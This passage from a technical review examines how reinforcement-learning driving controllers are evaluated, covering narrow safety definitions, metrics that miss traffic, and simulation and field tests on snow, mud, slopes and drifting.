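Goel and Chauhan used RL to adjust how far ahead a path-tracking controller looks. Delavari and colleagues cite their study for the finding that controllers' high success rates on empty roads drop quickly when moving obstacles or poor visibility are introduced, but give no figures for the drop. The planned remedy was to pair the controller with a separate motion planner. That is reasonable for a control policy, but it means the empty-road success rate measures only the controller and is little evidence of how the complete vehicle would perform.

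### What "safe" means in a lane-keeping study

In control theory, a system is "safe" as long as its state stays inside a set of acceptable states, called the safe set, which the researcher chooses. This definition is precise and useful, but what "safe" means in a given study depends on which states the researcher included.

*Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning* (2024) includes a preliminary task in which a car takes one corner in a CARLA town. Its safe set is

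|e| ≤ 1 m

where e is the car's distance from the centre line of the lane. The policy learns to maximise the probability of staying in this set over a period of up to five seconds. Now put a broken-down lorry in the middle of the lane. A car that drives straight at it has e = 0 and is perfectly safe by this definition until the moment of impact. A car that swerves two metres to avoid the lorry is unsafe. Nobody intended the definition for that situation, of course, but a reader who sees only the phrase "maximal safety probability" has no way of knowing.

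Other studies also leave out traffic. *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) describes the car with four numbers: its sideways position, its sideways speed, its heading and how fast its heading changes. A controller designed without regard to safety drifts outside a sideways limit of ±1.5, while the "safe" controller stays within it. This improves lane keeping, but none of the four numbers describes another vehicle, so the controller could not respond to one.

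*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses the strongest wording, reporting 100% safety on its lane-keeping task. Some of the methods it compares against track the lane only by frequently breaking the safety limits, so the result does separate good methods from bad ones. The vehicle is a "unicycle", a model that reduces the car to a single rolling wheel, and the reported tracking errors are in sideways position, speed and heading. The 100% result places the policy on only the first rung of the ladder of claims.

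Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Kamali Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, deserve credit for adding a condition that most lane-keeping studies leave out. The subtitle promises "safe autonomous lane-keeping", and the road is snowy. During training, a second network learns to interfere with the policy's commands, so that the command the car carries out is

(1 − α) × policy's command + α × adversary's command

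where α sets how strong the interference is. This stands in for slipping tyres and other disturbances, and a policy that copes with it should be less fragile. Aghdasian and colleagues also tried their policies on a small robotic car. The better of the two had the more accurate path tracking, which is good evidence about staying in a lane in snow. Stopping in snow is a different matter. The other policy receives the shape of the lane's centreline and the car's offset, heading and speed, so it has no input that would tell it about a car ahead.

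Even when a policy is rewarded in training for avoiding obstacles, only a test with obstacles can show whether it learned to do so. In *BLIP-FusePPO* (Hosseini Miangoleh, Aghdasian and Abdollahi, 2025), the policy receives lidar readings and a written description of the scene, which might mention a car ahead, and the reward favours a safe distance from obstacles. But the headline result is about the stability and adaptability of lane keeping.

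These examples can't show how common the habit is, and neither review of driving studies counts it. Kusuma and colleagues report, however, that transparency was the weakest point of the studies they graded, many of which failed to discuss their limitations adequately. The habit is understandable, because a car that wanders out of its lane may well hit something, so lane deviation is a legitimate safety measure. Delavari and colleagues class rewards for staying near the lane centre under "safety". A safety claim goes too far only when it relies on lane deviation alone.

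A title that used "stays within 1 m of the lane centre on one simulated bend" instead of "safe" would be longer and less attractive, but readers would know what was tested.

### What each metric can detect

Delavari and colleagues found 95 different metrics in the papers they reviewed, and Kusuma and colleagues found 14 in only 26 studies. Metrics with the same name can also have different definitions. Some of the 26 studies count a run as a success if the car finishes without a collision, while others also require a comfortable ride.

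The metric and the road both limit what a test can find. The table uses Kusuma and colleagues' definitions of six common metrics.

| Metric | Calculation | What it can detect on an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Runs with a collision, divided by all runs | Collisions with kerbs, poles and fences only |
| Success rate | Runs completed without a collision or rule violation, divided by all runs | Whether the car reaches the end and obeys the rules that apply there |
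| Centre deviation | Average distance from the lane centre | Tracking errors, though brief ones may vanish in the average |
| Lane-keeping accuracy | Time inside the lane, divided by total time | How long the car was outside the lane, but not how far |
| Average reward | Average total reward per run | Whatever the reward covers, except how the car treats other vehicles |
| Driving score | Weighted sum of several scores | The same, with full marks for avoiding other vehicles |

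The last row can make a policy look much better than it is. Suppose 50 of the 100 points in a driving score are for avoiding collisions with other vehicles. On an empty road, every policy gets those 50 points, even one that never learned to brake.

Averages can also hide a brief, large error, even for a pure control policy. If a lane keeper stays 10 cm from the centre for 99 seconds and is 2 m away for one second, its average deviation is only about 12 cm. In a lane 3.5 m wide, the middle of the car is 25 cm beyond the lane marking during that second. A car that stays 12 cm off centre throughout has the same average but never leaves its lane. Lane-keeping accuracy is also high, at 99%. Reporting the largest deviation alongside the average would reveal the error.

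Collision rates are the obvious alternative, and many researchers use them. Fifteen of the 26 studies in the review by Kusuma and colleagues report one, while three report centre deviation. The tables in the CARLA review list 72 papers that penalise collisions during training but only 35 that report a collision rate afterwards. The real gap is probably smaller, because the lists may be incomplete and some of the other papers use a success rate or a rule-violation score that includes collisions. Six of the 14 papers listed under lane deviation are not listed as reporting a collision rate.

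Collision rate is less informative when a test has no traffic. Delavari and colleagues list Goel and Chauhan's study under both collision rate and lane deviation. Because the study's roads were empty, a low collision rate would show only that the car had kept clear of the roadside, which the lane deviation had largely shown already.

The rate also depends on how much traffic the ego vehicle meets. A policy that crashes in 2% of runs among 450 vehicles and pedestrians may be far better than one that crashes in 2% of runs behind a single car. Researchers could make such results easier to interpret by dividing the number of collisions by the number of times the ego vehicle had to respond to another road user. This rate can't be calculated for an empty road, because the ego vehicle never has to respond to anyone.

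## Simulation experiments that put other vehicles and slippery roads back in

A test on an empty road cannot show how much the missing traffic matters. Researchers can measure this by training two policies that differ only in whether other vehicles appeared in training, then testing both among other vehicles. Folkers and colleagues did this in 2019 with their car-park policies.

### A car park with and without other cars

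The experiments used two policies. The Driver has to reach a target at a given speed, and the Stopper has to reach it and stop there. Each policy had two versions, one trained with other vehicles as obstacles and one without, with all other settings the same. Each version then attempted 10,000 randomly generated tasks that included other, stationary vehicles.

| Policy | Obstacle vehicles in training | Success | Collision | Out of time |
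|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes | 90.7% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| Driver | No | 87.5% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| Stopper | Yes | 80.8% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Stopper | No | 82.9% | 14.5% | 2.6% |

Without obstacle training, the Driver had 72% more collisions and the Stopper 26% more. Success rates changed much less, falling by 3.2 points for the Driver and rising by 2.1 points for the Stopper. Folkers and colleagues call the results "of similar quality", which is fair for success rates but not for collisions. Their table shows that only the Stopper improved without obstacle training, and only in success rate, although they write that the Driver did even better.

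The Stopper's successes and collisions could both rise because it ran out of time less often. Perhaps the version trained with obstacles was more hesitant around other cars. A success rate does not distinguish between a car that never reaches its parking space and one that hits another car. The average reward is even less useful, since it was slightly higher for the Stopper that had more collisions.

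With 10,000 tasks per version, these differences are much too large to come from chance in which tasks were sampled. Chance variation in training is harder to rule out without results from repeated runs.

Folkers and colleagues point out that many failures started with the car already heading for an obstacle it could not avoid. A real car would have made an emergency stop. The simulated car could brake at only 1.2 m/s², so it needed about 4.5 m to stop from its top speed of 12 km/h, whereas a real car on a dry road could stop in about 0.7 m. The collision rates therefore probably overstate how often a real car would crash.

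But impossible starts don't explain the gap between the two versions, because both faced them. They make the relative gap look smaller than it is. If 4% of the Driver's tasks were impossible, for example, its avoidable collisions about tripled, from 2.1% to 6.5% of tasks.

*Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2022) examined 64,000 random scenarios with moving obstacles and found that a collision was unavoidable in about 24% of them, while about 36% carried no collision risk. Only the remaining 40% or so could separate a good policy from a bad one. Test results would be easier to interpret if researchers reported the three groups separately.

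Policies trained without obstacle vehicles still had some ability to avoid them, likely because each cell in their input grid can take only three values. A parked car therefore probably looks much like the edge of the drivable area, which every version learned to avoid.

Leaving out the obstacles saved computing time because the simulator no longer had to simulate the car's perception in detail. Each round of training took 90 seconds instead of 150, which cut the maximum training time from 15 hours to 9. That saving is useful for early experiments, but it doesn't justify leaving out obstacles when training a policy that will control a real car.

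Folkers and colleagues later combined a Driver and a Stopper to control a full-size Volkswagen Passat with laser scanners at the front and rear. The car circled a real car park five times, and in separate examples it steered around an obstacle and stopped at a blockage. This puts the policy on the fourth rung of the ladder of claims, for one car park at low speed. Five laps are too few to detect a difference like the one between 6.1% and 10.5%, because even five laps without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 45% per lap.

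### Racing cars with more obstacles and opponents

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, varied both stationary obstacles and moving opponents in a simulator for one-tenth-scale racing cars. They compared a path follower that kept to the centre of the track, a gap follower that steered towards the widest opening, and a neural network trained by imitation learning rather than RL. The network learned to drive from camera images by copying a path-tracking controller on a track without obstacles, so, like the RL policies, it was trained without other vehicles.

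Each controller drove five one-minute runs for every combination of three speeds and two numbers of opponents, with and without stationary obstacles. Musau and colleagues conclude that safety generally fell as they added obstacles and opponents, but the pattern is less consistent when their collision results for stationary obstacles are added up.

| Controller | Runs with a collision, opponents only | Runs with a collision, opponents and stationary obstacles |
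|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 8 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Neural network | 21 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Gap follower | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Stationary obstacles made a large difference only to the path follower, which cannot steer around them. Speed mattered far more for the neural network, which crashed in 2 of 20 runs at 0.5 m/s and in 39 of 40 at 1 m/s or more. At the higher speeds it crashed too often for obstacles to add many more crashes, so those runs provide almost no evidence about the effect of leaving obstacles out of training.

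In the same experiments, Musau and colleagues calculated whether each action could lead to a collision within the next second. At 0.5 m/s with stationary obstacles, about 97% of the path follower's actions counted as safe, yet it collided in every run.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used RL to train a simulated race car with one other car on a two-lane track, then ran it with up to five. The policy could steer but not brake, because the throttle was constant.

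The study focused on a monitor that warns of dangerous situations, so it reports how well the monitor worked, not how often the policy crashed. Part of the monitor predicts where the cars will go. The average prediction error rose from 0.33 with one other car to 0.63 with up to five, then fell to 0.27 after further training on the new situations. After that training, the complete monitor caught 98% of the dangerous situations with up to five other cars, but about four in ten of its alarms were false.

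These results show that a prediction model can become less accurate in unfamiliar traffic, but they don't show that the policy became less safe. Lin and colleagues warn against assuming that unfamiliar inputs lead to failure. They discarded runs shorter than 25 steps, which removed 33 of 100 runs with one other car but only one or two of 100 with three or more. Since a run ended early only if the car crashed, early crashes seem to have been more common with one other car, the traffic the policy had trained in.

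### Denser traffic in a simulated town

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports success rates for policies trained in a town with 20 other vehicles and tested there with 0, 20 and 40. The paper's own policy, also called DriveVLM-RL, succeeded in 70%, 57% and 33% of runs respectively. A competing policy, ChatScene-PPO, did best on empty roads, succeeding in 90% of runs. DriveVLM-RL did best with 20 vehicles and with 40, where no competitor succeeded in more than 27% of runs. A team that chose its policy by testing only on empty roads would therefore have missed the one that did best in traffic.

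The falling success rates don't prove that the policies needed denser traffic in training, because dense traffic is harder for any driver. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train another policy with 40 vehicles and test both policies in traffic of that density. The car-park experiment made this kind of comparison, so it is better evidence about the effect of training, even though its obstacles never moved.

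The effect of heavier traffic can depend on how much a policy is disturbed. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared several RL methods at two traffic densities while deliberately disturbing the policies. None of the existing methods did significantly worse in the denser traffic when the disturbances were smallest, but three standard RL algorithms did when they were larger. In the denser traffic, another method's success rate fell from about 80% to below 10% as the disturbances grew. Similarly, in the braking example, a slippery road caused a crash only when there was also a stopped car ahead.

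### Snow and puddles in simulation

Most simulation studies of slippery roads leave out traffic. Aghdasian and colleagues studied lane keeping in snow, training their policies in CARLA at a friction coefficient of 0.6 and testing them at 0.5 on 50 random routes. They also added artificial snowflakes to the camera images and hid lane markings during training. The best policy's root-mean-square distance from the lane centre was 0.23 m, compared with 0.42 m for a standard RL method.

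Aghdasian and colleagues describe no other vehicles in the tests and leave "dynamic traffic environments" to future work, so the roads were apparently empty. The simulator ended a run if the car crashed or left its lane, but the results include only the tracking errors, not how often this happened.

A friction coefficient of 0.5 is also high for snow, given the values used earlier of 0.4 for a rainy road and 0.2 for a slippery winter road. From 50 km/h, a car needs at least 16 m to stop at a coefficient of 0.6, 20 m at 0.5 and 49 m at 0.2. Lowering the coefficient from 0.6 in training to 0.5 in testing therefore added less than 4 m to the stopping distance, while lowering it to 0.2 would have added about 33 m.

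Aghdasian and colleagues tested their small robotic car on a track made of tatami mats, with artificial snow to obscure the camera's view and patches of oil to reduce grip. They had first adjusted the policies using recordings of real driving, so this was not zero-shot transfer. They report no measurements of how closely the car followed the track. The test shows that the software can steer a small car on a slippery surface, but it does not establish that a full-size car would stay in its lane on snow.

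In *Lightweight Road Adaptive Path Tracking Based on Soft Actor–Critic RL Method*, Weng and Sun (2025) trained a path tracker in the CarMaker vehicle simulator and randomly lowered the friction in parts of the road. The learned policy chooses the acceleration and how strongly to correct sideways errors, and a hand-written formula uses that correction strength to calculate the steering angle. A second network identifies the road surface from camera images so that the policy can adapt to it.

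In simulation, the path tracker's largest sideways error was about 0.1 m on asphalt and paved roads and between 0.2 and 0.25 m on puddles. When the policy had incorrect information about the surface, the error on puddles stayed within 0.3 m. The RL method beat several conventional controllers easily, but it only slightly beat the best one, which plans ahead with a model of the vehicle's forces. On the same test path, the largest error was 0.235 m for the RL method and 0.240 m for that controller.

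Weng and Sun also ran their controller on a real 42 kg robot, but they ran the puddle tests in CarMaker. The robot's top speed was 3 m/s (10.8 km/h), and a car at 50 km/h needs about 21 times the distance to stop on the same surface. A puddle that barely disturbs the robot could make a car slide into the vehicle ahead. Weng and Sun list slopes and traffic as future work.

### Why a validated model is not a validated controller

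Traction control reduces engine or motor torque when the driven wheels start to spin. In one experiment, engineers drove an electric car in a straight line on polished ice and checked that their simulator reproduced the measurements. They then trained an RL traction controller in that simulator and tested it there at a friction coefficient of 0.085. It controlled wheel spin better than two conventional controllers that predict the wheels' motion.

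This result is more credible because the simulator was checked against a real car. But the ice test measured how the car responded to a particular set of torque requests. The learned controller may request torque faster or in a different pattern, and the simulator might predict the car's response to those requests incorrectly. RL makes this more likely, because training can exploit the simulator's errors.

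Feedback can also turn a small error in the model into a large error in the vehicle's behaviour. Suppose a controller corrects 80% of the latest wheel-spin error it has measured, and the simulator assumes that the measurement is one time step old. The error at the next step is then

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − 0.8eₜ₋₁

This error swings back and forth but dies away. If the measurement on the real car is two steps old, the last term becomes 0.8eₜ₋₂, and the swings grow by about 8% per step, doubling roughly every nine steps. At 100 steps a second, the model's delay is wrong by only a hundredth of a second. That difference determines whether the controller works, but an engineer comparing simulated and measured acceleration on a graph could easily overlook it.

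A controller therefore needs its own test on the vehicle, with the manoeuvres and surfaces that the safety claim covers. *Development of deep reinforcement learning traction controllers* extends the approach to a front-wheel-drive city car and a rear-wheel-drive saloon, and varies their mass, powertrain and tyre grip. However, the tests still take place in a detailed simulation and cover only straight-line acceleration from a standstill, so they provide no evidence about braking, cornering or other traffic.

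### Slippery roads with traffic on them

*SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts slippery roads, slopes and traffic into the same experiment. Twelve vehicles approach a lane closure on a two-lane road, and five have to merge into the open lane. The simulator calculates the forces at each wheel. It repeats the scene with the same starting positions and controllers, changing only the road, so any difference in the outcome comes from the road.

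The learned policies ran in 1,024 simulated scenes under each of 21 combinations of friction and slope. When the friction coefficient fell from 1 to 0.18, the rate at which vehicles got past the closure dropped by 18%, and the study's measure of collision risk rose by up to 29%. Lower friction made every controller worse at the task. It also affected vehicles in a lane where the road surface had not changed, because they had to react to others that were sliding, an effect that a test with a single car could not have revealed.

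Low speeds may be one reason the slippery road didn't have a larger effect. Traffic in the open lane moved at only 2 to 8 m/s, and even at 8 m/s a car can stop in about 18 m at a friction coefficient of 0.18. The slopes affected only a few policies, but that result might also change at higher speeds.

The experiment also tested whether a policy drives better when given information about the road ahead. In the original SceneFactory, Zhu and colleagues found that policies with information about the wet surface got into less severe conflicts. The average peak braking needed to avoid a crash fell from 58.7 to 27.8 m/s², but even the lower figure is more than three times what tyres can achieve on a dry road. The simulated "hard rain" had a friction coefficient of about 0.001, at which a real car could barely move, turn or stop. The policies with surface information had also trained on wet roads,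 so that training might explain the benefit instead.

SceneFactory-3D separates these two explanations. It continued training two groups of policies on varied roads and gave only one group information about the surface ahead. That group still did not anticipate slippery patches. The results also varied more between repeated training runs than between training methods, which is a reason for caution about experiments that don't report repeated runs, such as the car-park comparison.

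### Errors that training and testing share

The SceneFactory-3D benchmark comprises about 259,000 runs with twelve vehicles each. No proving ground could repeat that many near-collisions with identical starting positions, or change the grip of the road while keeping everything else the same. This makes simulation a good way to measure the effect of a single omission. But if the simulator has the same error in training and testing, the policy can score well by relying on it.

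Testing a policy in a different simulator from the one it was trained in can expose some of these errors. Zhu and colleagues trained policies in SceneFactory's detailed vehicle physics and then ran them with the simple bicycle model, where they succeeded 99.5% of the time. Policies trained with the bicycle model succeeded only 47.3% of the time in the detailed physics.

Good results in both simulators would not prove that a policy works on a real road, because both can have the same error. For example, both vehicle models in the original SceneFactory drive on flattened roads, so a policy that brakes too late on a hill could pass with either model.

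## Field experiments on slippery, sloping and uneven ground

Tests on real ground can expose errors that a policy's training and test simulators share. Researchers have tried learned controllers on grass, gravel, mud, snow and asphalt, in vehicles ranging from a 30 kg robot to a forestry machine that weighs about 17 tonnes unloaded. These experiments can support the claim on the fourth rung of the ladder of claims, that a controller tracks a path on a real vehicle under stated conditions, but the value of that result depends on the conditions.

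### What a real surface adds

Friction on real ground can change within a few metres. Suppose a car brakes hard with its left wheels on ice (μ = 0.1) and its right wheels on wet asphalt (μ = 0.4). If both sides carry the same weight, the car slows as though μ were 0.25 everywhere, but the stronger braking force on the right also twists it to the right. The single-track model merges the left and right wheels of each axle into one, so it cannot produce this twist.

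A slope shifts weight between the wheels, and a wheel that carries less weight has less grip. On a road that tilts sideways by 10 degrees, a car with wheels 1.5 m apart and a centre of mass 55 cm above the ground carries about 56% of its weight on the downhill side. Gravity also pulls the car sideways. At a friction coefficient of 0.35, holding a straight line across that slope uses half of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for turning and braking.

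Actuators also respond late. Lee and Joe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of a 4-Wheel Independent Steering Mobile Robot*, measured an average delay of 40 milliseconds in the motors of a small electric robot. Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, found delays of 0.2 to 0.7 seconds in the throttle of a hydraulic forestry machine. A car at 50 km/h travels 56 cm in 40 milliseconds, as far as the forestry machine travels in 0.7 seconds at 0.8 m/s, the speed its training encouraged it not to exceed.

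Finally, a real vehicle has to estimate where it is. Lee and Joe kept their GPS receiver stationary for ten minutes, and 95% of its horizontal errors stayed within 1.6 cm. It was this accurate because it used correction signals, whereas ordinary GPS can be wrong by metres. The forestry machine's receiver was also accurate but updated only eight times a second. At that rate, a car at 50 km/h would travel 1.7 m between updates.

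### A robot on a grass slope

Lee and Joe trained a path-tracking policy for a robot about half a metre long, with four wheels that steer independently. They compared it with Pure Pursuit, a geometric controller that picks a point on the path ahead and steers along an arc towards it. They tested both controllers at 0.6 m/s (about 2 km/h) in simulation, on flat grass, and on a bumpy grass slope that averaged 10 degrees.

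| Error | Simulation | Flat grass | Grass slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral, Pure Pursuit | 4.75 cm | 5.09 cm | 10.26 cm |
| Lateral, RL | 4.45 cm | 4.24 cm | 8.05 cm |
| *Reduction with RL* | *6.32%* | *16.7%* | *21.54%* |
| Heading, Pure Pursuit | 6.2° | 6.2° | 7.7° |
| Heading, RL | 5.2° | 5.7° | 7.3° |
| *Reduction with RL* | *16.00%* | *8.5%* | *4.78%* |
| Largest heading error, Pure Pursuit | 22.7° | 21.7° | 25.8° |
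| Largest heading error, RL | 13.8° | 21.7° | 24.9° |

All but the last two rows use root-mean-square errors. The RL policy performed better in every comparison, but the simulation was a poor predictor of how much better. Outdoors, its advantage grew in lateral error and shrank in heading. The percentages also don't show how much harder the slope was. The abstract gives an outdoor improvement of 21.54%, compared with 6.32% in simulation, but the policy's lateral error was 81% larger on the slope than in simulation.

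On flat grass, the simulator matched Pure Pursuit's real lateral error to within 7% and its heading error to within about 1%. It was less accurate for the RL policy, which reduced the largest heading error by 39% in simulation but had no such advantage on real grass. The policy may have learned to rely on some peculiarity of the simulator, but the largest error depends on a single moment, so the difference could also be due to chance.

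On the slope, the robot slid downhill from the path under both controllers. Pure Pursuit calculates its arc as if the robot goes where its wheels point, so the robot settles below the path, where the extra uphill steering balances the slide. The RL policy's inputs include points on the path ahead, its heading error, its speed and its rate of turn, but not the slope. Lee and Joe suggest that it infers the slip from the robot's motion. Its training terrain had bumps but no hills. The terrain's height varied by at most 10 cm, whereas a 10-degree hillside rises more than 5 m over the width of a typical training path.

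Lee and Joe acknowledge that Pure Pursuit can't compensate for slip, so beating it doesn't show that RL beats a controller designed for slopes. The differences are also small. On flat grass the two lateral errors differ by 8.5 mm, about half the error range of the stationary GPS receiver. Random noise largely averages out over a run, but a slow drift in the position estimate between runs would not, and Lee and Joe don't report how many runs they made. The 22 mm difference on the slope is more convincing.

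### The best simulated score, on real hydraulics

Field tests can also change which policy looks best. Wiberg and colleagues trained policies to drive the six-wheeled forestry machine to a target 25 m away by controlling its throttle, its steering and the height of each wheel. They trained policy A under ideal conditions, and policy B under the same conditions with a penalty for abrupt changes in its commands. For policies C1 and C2, they kept the penalty and added sensor noise and actuator delays. They then trained C2 further on rougher ground with boulders.

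Policy A scored highest in simulation, even when Wiberg and colleagues added noise and delays that it had never trained with. Its score fell sharply on a flat gravel car park. It had learned to switch its commands rapidly between extremes. The simulated machine still moved smoothly, but on the real machine the researchers could hear the hydraulic motors struggling rhythmically to build up and release pressure.

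C2 reached the target in all three of its drives (straight ahead, left and right), C1 in two and B in one. A satellite positioning fault ruined the data from two of Policy A's three drives. These counts are weak evidence by themselves. Even if B and C2 were equally good, C2 would get three of the four successes in their six drives one time in five. The recorded commands are stronger evidence because they show what Policy A did wrong.

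In some runs, the real machine shook and its hydraulics pulsated. The reward used for scoring had no term for either because nobody had anticipated them.

Wiberg and colleagues also drove the wheels on one side over a ramp. The machine would have tilted by about 14 degrees with its suspension locked, but Policy C2 kept the tilt to 6 degrees. When they moved the ramp to the other side, the machine got stuck on its chassis. They had restricted the policy to half of the suspension's range for safety, which left little room for error.

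The policies received a height map of the ground around the machine but made little use of it on a bumpy test course. Wiberg and colleagues drove the course with the obstacles on the map and again with the obstacles missing from it, and saw no apparent difference. The real measurements were too noisy to be conclusive, so they repeated the comparison in simulation. They found that the map had no effect on how the policy moved the wheels, and that the policy reacted to bumps only when the wheels reached them.

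*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning (2025)* reports that abrupt commands caused problems only on real hardware, as with the forestry machine. One policy set the wheel speed of a racing vehicle directly, and another set how fast the wheel speed changed. They performed about equally well in simulation. On the real vehicle, the policy with direct control often overran the track by more than 20 cm and couldn't finish ten laps without crashing.

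### Drifting on dry asphalt

A drifting car slides through a bend with its rear tyres beyond their grip limit while the driver steers against the turn. Researchers study drifting partly because a controller that can steer a sliding car might still avoid a crash after the car has lost grip.

In *Sim-to-Real Application of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous, Real Vehicle Drifting*, Tóth, Viharos and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to hold a steady drift in a production sports car at about 36 km/h, with the car pointing 19 degrees away from its direction of travel. During training they varied the friction coefficient μ between 0.6 and 0.95 to prepare the policy for different weather, places and tyre wear. They then ran it on the real car at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary with no further training.

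In the run that Tóth and colleagues plot, the car began to drift after 2.2 seconds and was still drifting when the run ended at 10 seconds. This is impressive for a policy trained entirely in simulation, but the run took place on the proving ground's flat, dry asphalt, where they measured a μ of about 1. That is slightly above the training range, although they write that they tested within it. The run therefore provides no evidence about the slippery end of the range. They leave surfaces with a μ below 0.6 to future work, and these would include wet roads at the 0.4 used earlier for rain.

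The largest mismatch between simulation and reality was in the engine, not the tyres. The real engine's torque lagged considerably behind the accelerator pedal, and the simulator only partly captured this lag. The real car took longer to reach the target drift and drove a smaller circle than in simulation, although the steering matched closely.

One way to capture such effects is to learn the simulator from the car's driving data. Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on recordings of normal driving and drifting to serve as the simulator. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, which replaces domain randomisation. Their policies drifted a full-size Toyota GR Supra and Lexus LC 500 through changing sets of waypoints without further training, with tracking errors as low as 10 cm. These policies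 and the one by Tóth and colleagues control only the steering and the engine, so they cannot brake.

*High-Speed Cornering Control and Real-Vehicle Deployment for Autonomous Electric Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2024) provides the clearest example of a policy that failed to transfer. The tests used a full-size electric car on two tight bends with an 11 m radius, one of them wet after rain. The RL policy was supposed to drift around each bend as fast as possible. A separate predictive controller, which plans its commands using a simple model of the car, was used to try to follow the path the RL policy had driven in simulation.

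| Controller | U-turn (180°) | Wet right-angle turn (90°) |
|---|---|---|
| RL policy, in simulation | Finished in 4.52 s | Finished in 2.81 s |
| RL policy, on the car | Failed after 101° | Failed after 47° |
| Predictive controller, on the car | Failed after 142° | Finished in 6.43 s |
| Both combined, on the car | Finished in 4.81 s | Finished in 3.19 s |

With the RL policy alone, the vehicle reached 12.7 m/s on the U-turn, compared with 11.0 m/s in simulation, and hit the edge of the track soon after it began to drift. Zhao and colleagues think the main cause was changing grip, especially as the sliding tyres heated up. Neither the RL policy nor the predictive controller could complete the U-turn alone, but they could when the RL policy supplied the main commands and the predictive controller corrected deviations from the simulated path.

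This solution requires somebody to find a matching bend in a library and simulate the policy driving around it before the car reaches the real one, so it suits a racetrack much better than the crest of an unfamiliar hill.

Suplin and Yechiel (2025), in *From Simulation to Reality*, studied steering for collision avoidance. They report that a policy trained in simulation performed aggressive manoeuvres on a real vehicle without further training, with results competitive with leading controllers.

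Many other drifting experiments use model cars. In *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with domain randomisation, then used it to drive a one-tenth-scale car in circles, through changes of direction and along paths of varying curvature. Some recent work uses only simulation. In *At the Limit*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested their drifting policies on a digital twin, a simulated copy of a small racing car.

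With the same friction coefficient, a one-tenth-scale car completes an equivalent manoeuvre about 3.2 times as fast as a full-size one, so a 40-millisecond delay affects it as much as a 126-millisecond delay would affect the full-size car. Small cars are therefore harder to control in this respect, but they cannot reproduce the engine lag that Tóth and colleagues found or the strain on a 17-tonne machine's hydraulics.

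### Thirty minutes of off-road driving

Some real driving can partly make up for a simulator that omits the ground almost completely. In *OTTR*, Nagariya, Kalathil and Saripalli (2021) trained one path-tracking policy in a simulator with no forces between tyres and terrain. They tested it on two off-road vehicles, the 280 kg Warthog and the 1,590 kg Moose, over grass, mud, gravel and dust. They had recorded the test paths by driving the vehicles at 4 m/s (about 14 km/h).

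They then collected 30 minutes of driving data by giving a vehicle fixed combinations of speed and turning rate for five seconds at a time and recording where it went. They gave the policy each recorded path as the target and adjusted the network until its commands resembled those that had produced the path. The policy thus learned how each vehicle responds to commands without a hand-written model of how mud affects its motion.

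After the policy was adapted using real data, the Warthog's largest error on one test path fell from 2.5 m to 1.1 m, compared with 2.2 m for a conventional model-based controller. On a second path with rough ground and changes in elevation, it fell from 2.5 m to 1.2 m. The heavier Moose improved less, from 3 m to 2 m on one path and from 3 m to 2.1 m on the other.

These gains are large, but Nagariya and colleagues used field-test results to decide how long to train on the real data. Errors began to rise again after 30 passes through the data for the Warthog and 50 for the Moose. The reported errors are therefore somewhat lower than should be expected on new terrain. An error of 1.1 m is also too large for a road, where a car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has only 85 cm to spare on each side.

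### Mud, snow and ice

Dai and Zhou (2026), in *The Lateral Control of Unmanned Vehicles Based on Neural Network Identification*, tested a 1,300 kg vehicle on normal, muddy and snowy roads, with friction coefficients from 0.85 down to 0.2. A neural network learns from real driving data how the vehicle moves, and a predictive controller uses that model to choose the steering. Although this controller is not an RL policy, the experiment included real snow, unlike the robotic-car test by Aghdasian and colleagues.

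At about 20 km/h, the vehicle's average deviation on straight sections was 0.178 on the normal road, 0.189 in mud and 0.207 on snow, apparently in metres. On bends it was 0.235, 0.273 and 0.304. At least one of the figures for snowy bends must be wrong, because the average, 0.304, exceeds the largest deviation listed in either direction, 0.301.

If the general pattern is right, poor grip made tracking only moderately worse. The low speed may explain much of this, because a bend with a 50 m radius requires less than a third of the available grip at 20 km/h, even when μ is 0.2. Dai and Zhou compared their controller with others in simulation but not on the road, so a much simpler controller might have done just as well in the snow.

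Researchers at Stanford University also gave full-size cars a learned vehicle model. According to Stanford News' *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions*, the controller performed about as well as an experienced racing driver at the limits of friction on a racetrack. TechCentral reports that one of the cars, a Volkswagen GTI, also drove on an icy test track near the Arctic Circle, where it skidded around corners and learned from the results.

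Engineers trained an RL policy to distribute torque between the front and rear axles of a full-size electric sports car during a controlled slide while a human driver steered. On a watered circuit with an estimated μ of 0.35, the policy kept the slide stable, though the car's angle oscillated. The engineers tested sudden changes in friction only in simulation, so it is not known from the field test how the policy would perform if the car suddenly drove onto ice.

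*Aggressive Autonomous Control on Snow and Ice* gives a rough idea of how much a slippery surface changes the task. It used a one-fifth-scale car and an existing control program, without RL. The car's top speed was 7.51 m/s on dirt, 48% lower on snow and 53.9% lower on ice. The grip needed to take a bend rises with the square of the speed, so if cornering grip limited the car, snow provided about 27% of the grip of dirt, and ice about 21%.

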